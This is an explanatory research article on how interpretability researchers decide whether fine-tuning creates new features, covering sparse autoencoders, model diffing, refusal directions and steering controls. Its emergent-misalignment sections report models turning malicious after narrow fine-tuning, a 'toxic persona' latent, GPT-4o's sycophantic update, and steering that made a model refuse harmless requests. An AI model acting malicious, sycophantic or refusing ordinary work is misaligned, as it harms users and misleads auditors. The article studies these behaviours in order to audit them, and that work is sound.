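# What Counts as a New Feature Created by Fine-Tuning

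## Features, directions and four meanings of "new"

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. It takes far less computation than the original training, yet it accounts for much of what users notice. Researchers who compare the two models' internals often report that the fine-tuned model has features that the base model lacks. This claim depends on assumptions about what a feature is and how to find one, and calling a feature "new" can mean at least four things.

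### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in several studies of fine-tuning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the activation it received instead of overwriting it. The activation at any depth therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

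A direction is a unit vector in the space of possible activations. For an activation h and a direction d, the inner product d·h measures how far h extends along d. A layer writes to d when its output has a component along d, and a later layer reads d when its output depends on d·h.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more precise definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary mixture such as "cat plus car". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes properties that a network has discovered but people have no word for. They tentatively chose a third definition, that features are properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a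 neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

Most work assumes that features correspond to directions, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, with one direction for each feature and a weight for how strongly the feature is present. The evidence for this is reasonably good. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"; simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations; and adding a direction to a model's activations, known as steering, can change its behaviour in the expected way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception, in which the days of the week lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, so the concept takes up two dimensions instead of one. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation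 that holds in some settings. Under this assumption, whether fine-tuning gave a model a new feature becomes a question about which directions the model uses, when, and for what.

### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model uses this to store more features than it has dimensions, giving them directions that overlap slightly.

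Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks, which had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

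Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so the inner product of any two is −½. If the first feature is present with strength 2 and the others are absent, then h = 2d₁, and its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are spurious, and setting negative numbers to zero removes them, which recovers the features exactly. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

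Whether large language models work this way remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when features do not outnumber neurons. If the hypothesis holds, a base model's activations will have some component along almost any direction, because other features overlap with it. So if we call a feature new because the base model has nothing along its direction, we can only mean that the component there is below some threshold, which somebody has to choose.

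### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

Nobody hands researchers the list of a model's features, so they estimate one. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. The list is the dictionary, and its entries are latents. Each latent j has an encoder vector uⱼ and a threshold term bⱼ, which decide when it is active, and a decoder vector dⱼ, which it contributes to the reconstruction. In symbols:

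- Encoder: fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·h + bⱼ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Decoder: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant offset.
- Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), averaged over a large sample of activations.

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total latent activity, and λ sets its weight. Researchers normally fix the decoder vectors at length 1. Otherwise the network could halve every f and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

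In this example, the dictionary contains only the same three directions in the plane, with uⱼ = dⱼ, no thresholds, no offset and λ = 0.1. Latent 1 stands for French text, latent 2 for the mention of a weapon and latent 3 for a polite request. A French text with no mention of a weapon and no polite request gives h = 2d₁. The encoder returns (2, 0, 0), the decoder reconstructs h perfectly, and the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

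Now suppose the French text mentions a weapon, with strength 1, so that h = 2d₁ + d₂. The inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0). The weapon latent is zero because −1 of interference from the French feature cancels the weapon's own contribution of +1 to the second inner product. An inactive latent therefore does not prove that its feature is absent. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.90, although the correct code (2, 1, 0) would have a loss of only 0.30.

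The penalty also causes errors on inputs that the dictionary handles well. In the first example, a threshold that lowered latent 1 from 2 to 1.95 would add 0.0025 to the error and reduce the penalty by 0.005. Training therefore pushes latent activations below their true values, an effect known as shrinkage.

Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it is not a count of the model's features. The survey distinguishes "latents" from "features" because it still has to be established that the two match. Good scores are not enough to establish this, since SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

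### Comparing two models, and three parts of a feature

Model diffing compares the internals of a base model with those of its fine-tuned version to find out what fine-tuning changed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) attributes the method's appeal to the fact that fine-tuning involves much less training than pretraining, so its changes should be limited in scope and easier to understand than either model as a whole.

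To say what differs, one has to take a feature apart. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on the concept's expression. That definition joins three things which training can alter separately:

- its triggers, meaning the inputs on which the feature is active, which the earlier layers determine;
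- its direction, on which those layers write;
- its effects, meaning what the later layers do when they read that direction.

A representation should be distinguished from its effects, because the effects can also depend on later layers. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, replaced the layers of the base Gemma 2 2B, a few at a time, with the corresponding layers of its chat-tuned version. With about half of them replaced, the hybrid followed instructions, but early in the replacement it answered the question "Who trained you?" with "ChatGPT by OpenAI". It named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. They guess that the chat-tuned layers had represented "I am a chatbot" and that the remaining base layers, which had learned from web text, converted this into the most familiar chatbot. If so, the same internal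 state produced different answers depending on which later layers received it.

### Four meanings of "new"

Given these three parts, someone who says "fine-tuning created a new feature" might be making any of four claims. A *new distinction* means the fine-tuned model's activations separate inputs that the base model's activations do not. A *new direction* means the fine-tuned model writes to a direction that the base model does not write to. *New triggers* means an old direction is now active on different inputs. *New effects* means an old direction is active on the same inputs as before but now affects later layers differently.

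Refusal can be new in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose four chat models, each fine-tuned from a different base model, all decline to explain how to build a bomb.

| Sense of "new" | The base model | The fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| New distinction | Its activations do not separate a request for bomb-making instructions from a request for a recipe. | Its activations separate the two. |
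| New direction | Its activations separate the two, but only through a joint pattern over several directions: weapons, chemistry, instructions. | It writes on a single direction, unused by the base model, whenever a request is dangerous. |
| New triggers | A direction for "a speaker declines" is active in stories and letters where somebody turns down a request. It is inactive after the bomb question. | The same direction is active after the bomb question. |
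| New effects | A direction for "dangerous request" is active after the bomb question, and later layers use it to predict a forum moderator's warning. | The same direction is active on the same inputs, and later layers turn it into "I can't help with that." |

The four chat models behave alike, but the first has learned to recognise something new, while the last has only learned to respond differently to something its base model already recognised.

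The categories in the table can overlap. Fine-tuning may put a distinction that the base model never drew on a direction that the base model used for another purpose, which is both a new distinction and a case of new triggers. The category also depends on the layer. If later layers respond differently to an old direction at layer 13, the activations at layer 20 change, and a researcher who looked only at layer 20 would describe this as a change in triggers.

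Whether the base model's activations separate two cases also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze a model that stores two rare features as opposites in a single dimension. The best linear classifier recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it. A failed linear test on the base model therefore does not show that a distinction is missing. A successful test is only weak evidence that the base model had the distinction, because even networks with random weights make many properties of the input linearly readable. Anyone claiming that a distinction is new has to specify the decoder and the accuracy required.

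Real refusal features are no easier to classify. Using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the base and chat models together, Minder and colleagues found several refusal-related latents in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B that seem to belong only to the chat model. One responds strongly to "How to build a bomb?" (an activation of about 76). Another stays at zero on that question but reaches about 48 on a hostile remark about French people. When Dumas and colleagues steered the model with such latents, it refused to answer the harmless question "How do I make cheese?", citing safety in one case and harmful stereotypes in another. These results give evidence of what activates the latents and how they affect the model's output. But Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a truly novel latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted, so the bomb latent could belong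 in either the second or third row of the table.

Finding a refusal direction that existed before fine-tuning would not settle whether fine-tuning created a new refusal feature. Earlier research identified a single direction that steers models towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction may not be the only or the complete way a model represents refusal.

### The common view, and what hangs on it

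Most researchers expect fine-tuning mainly to adjust what is already there. In its survey of earlier work, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) states that fine-tuning "primarily modulates existing capabilities rather than creating new ones". It cites studies in which fine-tuning reweighted existing components, strengthened circuits already in the base model, left the lower layers largely intact, and moved the weights only a short distance. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also cites a finding that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned versions, with a fairly small fraction of features reshaped.

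In the same paper, Minder and colleagues also write that conclusive evidence for this view "remains elusive". They note that much of the earlier work relied on ad hoc techniques, followed one narrow circuit, or studied toy models, and that nobody knows whether its methods would scale to the fine-tuning that large models actually undergo. The supporting studies also measure different things, and few of them bear on all four meanings of "new". If a base model's dictionary still reconstructs the fine-tuned activations, that is evidence that fine-tuning did not add many new directions. It is much weaker evidence about triggers, since the same decoder vectors can serve on different inputs, and no evidence about effects in later layers. Small weight changes are compatible with any row of the table. The claim that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is there could therefore be true of directions but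 false of distinctions.

The difference matters in practice to anyone auditing a fine-tuned model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the task to reviewing a software update, where a programmer doesn't reread a million lines of code because a tool shows the fifty that changed. The hope is that an auditor could likewise review only the features that a new model has and a trusted one lacks. Anthropic acknowledges that this would still leave a lot of work, since one comparison can turn up thousands of such features, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to a meaningful risk.

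But the plan relies on the dangerous change appearing on the list. A new direction probably would appear there, but new triggers for an existing direction might not, because the direction is in both models and an auditor who sets aside everything they share would miss the change. New effects are even harder to detect. A monitor that reads the direction gives the same readings on both models even though they behave differently, so the auditor has to intervene on the direction, or follow it into later layers, to notice the change.

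Anthropic's motivating example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with the previous version might have flagged the change before release. Dumas and colleagues note that base models reportedly show sycophancy too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often it occurs and what triggers it. If that is how GPT-4o changed, a tool that lists only new directions could have found nothing.

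## Strengthening a direction the base model barely uses

In amplification, fine-tuning strengthens a direction that the base model already uses, without changing the inputs on which the model writes to it. This creates nothing new in any of the four senses, since the distinction, the direction, its triggers and the effect of each unit of strength all stay the same. If GPT-4o became sycophantic because an old tendency grew stronger, for example, only the strength of that tendency changed. Such changes are easy to mistake for new features because a stronger signal can cross the threshold at which a latent activates, or at which people judging the model by its behaviour notice a difference.

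### How a stronger signal comes to look like a new one

Suppose one component of a layer responds to a property of the input and writes along a direction d. Its strength along d is a = r·w·x, where x is the amount of the property in the input, r is the weight with which the component reads it, and w is the weight with which it writes. With r = 1, w = 0.3 and x = 1, the strength in the base model is 0.3. If fine-tuning doubles w, the strength doubles on every input, reaching 0.6 on this one. This constant ratio distinguishes amplification from a change of triggers, which would raise the strength on some inputs and leave it unchanged on others.

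Gradient descent strengthens a weak direction more readily than it builds a new one. The strength a changes with the write weight w at the rate r·x, and with the read weight r at the rate w·x. A component that already reads the property and writes a little along d therefore responds to training at once. If both weights are zero, both rates are zero, and gradient descent changes neither weight. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, so building a new path is usually slow rather than impossible.

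Suppose that an SAE has a latent for this direction with a threshold of 0.5, so that its activation is ReLU(a − 0.5). In the base model a is 0.3 and the latent is inactive. Fine-tuning raises a to 0.6, and the latent fires with an activation of 0.1. A comparison of active latents would show a new one, although the underlying signal only doubled. On another input, where a is 0.8 in the base model, the latent was already active at 0.3. Doubling a raises that activation to 1.1, an increase by a factor of about 3.7 rather than 2. Because the latent fired on only one of these inputs before fine-tuning and now fires on both, amplification can also look like a change in what triggers the latent.

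Behaviour has a similar threshold, because a model's probabilities follow an S-shaped curve as log-odds increase. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of −6 and each unit of strength along d adds 2.

| Strength along d | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
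| 4 | 2 | 88% |

At strength 1, the base model shows the behaviour in about 2% of responses, so a sample of twenty responses would contain no instance of it roughly 70% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the strength to 4, the behaviour appears in 88% of responses. The model has no new direction, and later layers use the old one exactly as before, though it is natural to describe the change as the model acquiring something.

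The jump in behaviour does not prove amplification, because a new effect of the old direction could also produce it. If the strength stayed at 1 but later layers became four times as sensitive to d, each unit would add 8 to the log-odds and the probability would again be 88%. Telling the two apart requires measuring the strength along d in both models.

### Looking for the direction in the base model

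The most direct test is to project the base model's activations on d and compare inputs that have the property with inputs that lack it, but noise can hide a small difference when the sample is small. Suppose the projections vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2, which is about what Gemma 2 2B would show if an activation of length 96 spread evenly over its 2,304 dimensions (96/√2304 = 2), and the base model's true difference is 0.3. With 32 prompts in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is 2·√(2/32) = 0.5, and a researcher would probably report that the base model has nothing along d. With 800 prompts in each group, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the same difference is three standard errors above zero.

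The projection also needs a comparison with other directions, because superposition gives a base model some component along almost any direction. Random directions are a lenient control, since a direction that carries any real information will beat them. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activation gave a small set of "persona" directions in each of four subject areas. These sets overlapped across areas by 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical, which is 657 times the overlap expected from random sets. But the corresponding sets for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. The shared persona directions also overlapped the shared style directions by 0.182, which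 is over a hundred times chance but below the 0.30 threshold that Nadaf had set in advance for treating the two as the same thing. With only a random control, one could have concluded that persona was just style.

A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, tests whether any direction separates the two groups, so its success is evidence that the distinction is present in the base model, but not that d is. Because each activation has 2,304 entries, a linear probe can generally separate 2,000 prompts perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Only its accuracy on new prompts is therefore evidence, and a second probe trained on shuffled labels gives the baseline. The labels can also coincide with something simpler, for example if every harmful request mentions a weapon and no harmless one does.

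The direction that best decodes a property also does not have to be the one that drives the behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that, in models that call external tools such as a search engine, steering with the difference between two mean activations suppressed tool calls far more strongly than steering with the probe's direction.

Steering the base model with d is a popular test because its results are easy to see. If adding d makes the base model show the behaviour, its later layers can turn d into that behaviour. But those layers could respond to d even if no ordinary input makes the base model write to that direction. In that case, d would count as new in the fine-tuned model under the definition of a new direction, even though steering the base model would succeed.

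Steering along d can work even when later layers do not read d at all. Suppose that in the table above they instead read a direction e, on which the base model writes nothing, and that d and e have an inner product of 0.1. Adding 40 units of d then adds 4 units of e, which raises the probability of the behaviour from 0.25% to 88%. Steering doses are often large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that calibrated steering vectors were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations, and therefore compared them with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended word task had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, but three vectors from other tasks scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored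 only 0.175 in the Qwen model, so an experimenter who used only random controls would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the intended vector.

For that reason, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers with the average of several refusal latents, uses both random vectors and random sets of latents as controls. A failure to steer is also inconclusive. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in nonlinear form, for which the usual steering vector fails because it does not line up with the model's output.

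Removing d from the base model is a better test of whether the model uses it than adding d. If the base model sometimes shows the behaviour, and stops when an experimenter subtracts the component along d from every activation, that is evidence that the model was using the component. Removal can still damage other features that overlap with d, so it too needs controls. It also works only if the base model shows the behaviour often enough to detect a drop, which is a problem for most candidates but, surprisingly, not for refusal.

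### Refusal before fine-tuning

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 chat models had a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They described refusal as a behaviour that develops only during fine-tuning. But in the base versions of four models, harmful instructions already differed from harmless ones along the chat model's refusal direction, so by the projection test the direction existed before fine-tuning.

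Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, then gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted as refusals any responses that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. The increase from 48% to 90% is a shift of about 2.3 in log-odds, slightly more than one unit of strength in the example above.

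Each model's refusal direction is its mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean on harmless ones, computed from 32 pairs. Adding the direction, whether it came from the base or the chat model, made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Subtracting it from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals. This removal result is much stronger evidence than the steering result that the base models already used the direction. For these two models, amplification is a good description of what fine-tuning did.

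LLaMA 1's base version also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the direction did not stop the refusals. They were short and blunt, while those of the chat version were long and moralising. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims not to understand or not to be able. They suggest that the training data may explain the difference, because Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 learned from text gathered after the release of ChatGPT, which may include ChatGPT's refusals, whereas LLaMA 1's web data ends before November 2022. Commenters added that the Gemma developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and that Qwen's next generation trained partly on synthetic text and instruction data. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and one exception among three models is not enough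 to decide between these explanations. If the newer base models did learn to refuse from other chat models' output, fine-tuning still amplified a direction they already had, but that direction came from earlier chat training.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Du, Li and colleagues' *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They extracted refusal directions separately from the base Llama 3.1 8B, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the finished Instruct model. The base direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. Adding it to the Instruct model made that model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the model's own direction. Removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 95%, compared with 1% when they removed the model's own. The same method can detect continuity between models. It found almost the same direction separating true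 statements from false ones in all three, and the base version of that direction changed the Instruct model's answers as effectively as the Instruct model's own.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kissane and colleagues mostly asked whether the chat model's direction works in the base model, while Du and colleagues asked whether a direction estimated from the base model works in the chat model. Du and colleagues' base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts may reflect the topic more than any decision to refuse. A poor estimate from the base model does not prove that it lacks the chat direction. Directions do sometimes transfer from base to fine-tuned models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction from a base model makes a reasoning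 model backtrack. Still, anyone who says that fine-tuning merely strengthened refusal in Llama 3.1 now has to show it. In the model with only supervised fine-tuning, adding the base direction caused it to refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction left its refusals of harmful ones unchanged at 99%. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour in a model that does not rely on it.

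### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a large behavioral change that researchers attribute to amplification. Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of the base model. They ran it on the chat-tuned GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 6,000 incorrect answers in one domain. For each latent, they averaged the activation over 44 prompts likely to elicit misalignment, then ranked the latents by how much that average had risen.

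Wang and colleagues steered with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent. The strongest, the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text and to chat prompts that ask the model to play an unscrupulous role. Adding its decoder vector made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers propose that the model learned such personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthened them because they made the bad answers more probable, which also brought out the personas' other traits.

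One of their measurements closely fits the log-odds example, where a strengthening signal has little visible effect until it reaches the steep part of the curve. When only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, but the measured rate of misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment became visible at around 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

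The latent has recognisable triggers in text that no fine-tuning produced, which is good evidence that it was present before fine-tuning but weaker evidence that fine-tuning only amplified it. A dictionary learned from the base model can express a change only in terms of the base model's latents, so any change along an unfamiliar direction would end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over latents that overlap with that direction. This SAE also keeps only the 64 strongest latents for each token, so a latent can be present in the activation but be set to zero because others are stronger. An average also cannot distinguish amplification from new triggers. If "hey I feel bored" produced a small component along the persona direction before fine-tuning and a larger one after, the direction was amplified, but if it produced none before, the direction has acquired a new trigger. Wang and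 colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was already known.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and again found features that cause misalignment. They compared a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel. About 20% of the features they selected for their meaning produced misalignment when used for steering. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same list of the 200 that had risen most. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones, so steering alone does not explain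 the effect. Among the selected features, the size of the rise did not predict the strength of the effect, which is evidence against judging a feature's importance by how much it rose.

Steering with a single feature of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning never got any of the four models above 35%. The feature can drive the behaviour, but steering pushed it beyond the range that training reached, so its effect under steering overstates its share in the fine-tuned model. Nadaf's results are similar. Adding the persona directions to a model that had never seen the harmful data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, more than in the fine-tuned model used for comparison. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the persona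 directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention was less specific to misalignment than the zero suggests. And because Nadaf took the directions from a chat model, their presence before this fine-tune does not show that the base model had them.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, come closer to the base model by moving a persona direction between two Qwen2.5 models that share only their pretraining. The transplant had a small but real effect, producing misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. They also found that amplification depends on the fine-tuning method. On the same insecure code, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a compact correction to frozen weights, made Qwen2.5-32B misaligned in 3.4% of answers, while training all the weights did so in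 0.3%. The cosine between the persona direction and the overall shift in the model's activations was +0.17 for the smallest LoRA correction and −0.10 for full training, so full training moved the model away from the persona. Even at +0.17, the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the shift, so amplification can explain the behaviour and still be a small part of what fine-tuning changed.

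A model can also reach the same behaviour without amplifying the expected features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized the strengthening of a fixed set of latents during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains without hurting performance on the trained task. Misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

### How weak counts as absent

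Because features overlap, "absent" can only mean "below some cut-off", and reasonable rules for setting the cut-off disagree. In one of the two worked examples, fine-tuning raised the strength from 0.3 to 0.6, and in the other from 1 to 4, assuming both are measured on the same scale.

| Rule for calling a direction absent from the base | 0.3 → 0.6 | 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base strength is below 0.5 | Absent | Present |
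| Base strength is below a third of the fine-tuned strength | Present | Absent |

An absolute cut-off is useful for finding out what a given detector would have registered in the base model, while a relative one is useful to an auditor who wants to know how much of the present signal is due to fine-tuning. Latent Scaling, a regression that compares a latent's presence in two models, also needs cut-offs on a ratio.

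Asking whether the direction does anything in the base model doesn't remove the need to choose, because the answer depends on the measure and the inputs. In the second example, removing the direction lowers the probability of the behaviour from 1.8% to 0.25%. Many people would call that drop of less than two percentage points negligible, but it cuts the odds by a factor of more than seven. In the discussion under the post by Kissane and colleagues, one participant reported that the base model Pythia 12B, with no fine-tuning, refused 13% of harmful requests after a plain prompt and 100% after a prompt that introduced a helpful, polite assistant.

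Any cut-off is therefore a choice, and a claim that fine-tuning created a feature should state it, along with the layer, prompts and control directions used in the measurement. Often the choice will not matter. A base model that refuses half of all harmful requests has refusal under almost any cut-off. But the choice matters a good deal for rankings like the one Wang and colleagues used, which order latents by the increase in their average activation. A latent that went from 0 to 1 ties with one that went from 5 to 6, though the first may be new and the second has grown by a fifth. Publishing the starting value beside the increase would let readers apply their own cut-off.

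## Adding a direction to a space that is already full

If the base model has only noise along a direction, amplification cannot explain why the fine-tuned model uses it, which suggests that fine-tuning added the direction. Under superposition the base model has no empty dimensions, so "new" cannot mean that the direction lies outside the span of the old ones.

### Why the span settles nothing

The span of a set of directions is all the vectors that one can build by adding them in any amounts, including negative ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 directions span the whole space if none is a combination of the others. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions will almost certainly have such a set among its feature directions. Any direction, even a random one, is then a combination of the existing feature directions.

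In the example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, let d₁ stand for French text and d₂ for the mention of a weapon. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature for "the user is a child" on a direction d₄ midway between them, so that d₄ = d₁ + d₂ exactly. An input with the child feature at strength 2 then produces the same activation as a French text that mentions a weapon, with both features at strength 2, so nobody could distinguish the two inputs by that activation alone.

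Xie and Alanwar (2026) make a similar complaint about weights in *The Intruder Threshold*. They point out that arguments from span cannot distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA, although the two methods change a model's weights in visibly different ways. Researchers can instead ask how close the nearest old direction is to the new one, how few old directions are needed to rebuild it, and whether adding it allows a shorter description of the activations.

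### The nearest old direction

The cosine similarity of two unit vectors is their inner product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Under the simplest test, a direction is new if its cosine with every known direction is below some cut-off. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, applied this test to pairs of SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. They called a latent in the larger SAE "novel" if its highest cosine with any latent in the smaller one was below 0.7 for GPT-2 small, or below 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. They chose these cut-offs after an exploratory analysis of whether adding a latent to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error.

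A latent for the phrase "make sure", from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, had no match with cosine similarity above about 0.3 in a dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error was 3.29 on inputs where the latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a much larger gap than in the larger dictionary (2.52 against 2.23). The low similarity did identify information that the smaller dictionary lacked. But both dictionaries describe the same GPT-2, with no fine-tuning in between, and 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had low similarity to every latent in the smaller one. A latent without a match in the base model's dictionary may therefore be a feature that the base model already had. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by training a second dictionary on the base model and counting its unmatched latents.

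The test also needs a chance level. The squared cosines between a unit vector and 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and a typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/64, or 0.016. The largest of N roughly normal values lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the best match between a random vector and N random directions in d dimensions is about √(2 ln N / d). For N = 131,072 and d = 4,096, this gives √(23.6 / 4,096), or about 0.08, a slight overestimate.

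Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, provide a real case of that size. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using a crosscoder with 131,072 latents, some of them reserved for each model. They also derived "persona vectors" for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour from Llama's activations, without using any dictionary. The closest matches to these vectors among the crosscoder's Llama decoder vectors had similarities of only 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. They took these low values as confirmation that the vectors were "novel directions", meaning new to the dictionary rather than created by fine-tuning.

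| Setting | Dimensions | Directions | Chance level | Cosine used or found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, smallest SAE | 768 | 768 | 0.13 | Cut-off 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller SAE | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.09 | Cut-off 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, persona vectors | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 | Best matches 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic data | 256 | 2,048 | 0.24 | Cut-off 0.8 |

The persona vectors' best matches in the dictionary are three to five times the chance level, so the dictionary is at least somewhat related to them. But the same cosine of 0.26 would be unremarkable in the 256-dimensional synthetic data, where a random vector would match nearly as well. Whether a cosine is high or low depends on the number of dimensions and directions.

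Even then the chance level is only a lower bound, because trained decoder vectors are not random. They concentrate in the directions where activations vary most, and so does any direction extracted from the same activations. If the hallucination vector and all the decoder vectors lay at random within the same 350 of the 4,096 dimensions, the expected best match would be 0.26. A fairer control would apply the same procedure to a meaningless contrast, such as the difference between the mean activations of two random halves of the prompts. Nadaf's writing-style control served the same purpose.

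A fixed cut-off can also make a gradual change look sudden, and the clearest evidence comes from weights. Any weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, ranked by how strongly the matrix maps one onto the other. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reported that matrices fine-tuned with LoRA contain "intruder dimensions", high-ranking singular vectors with low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix. It found none among the ten highest-ranked singular vectors after full fine-tuning.

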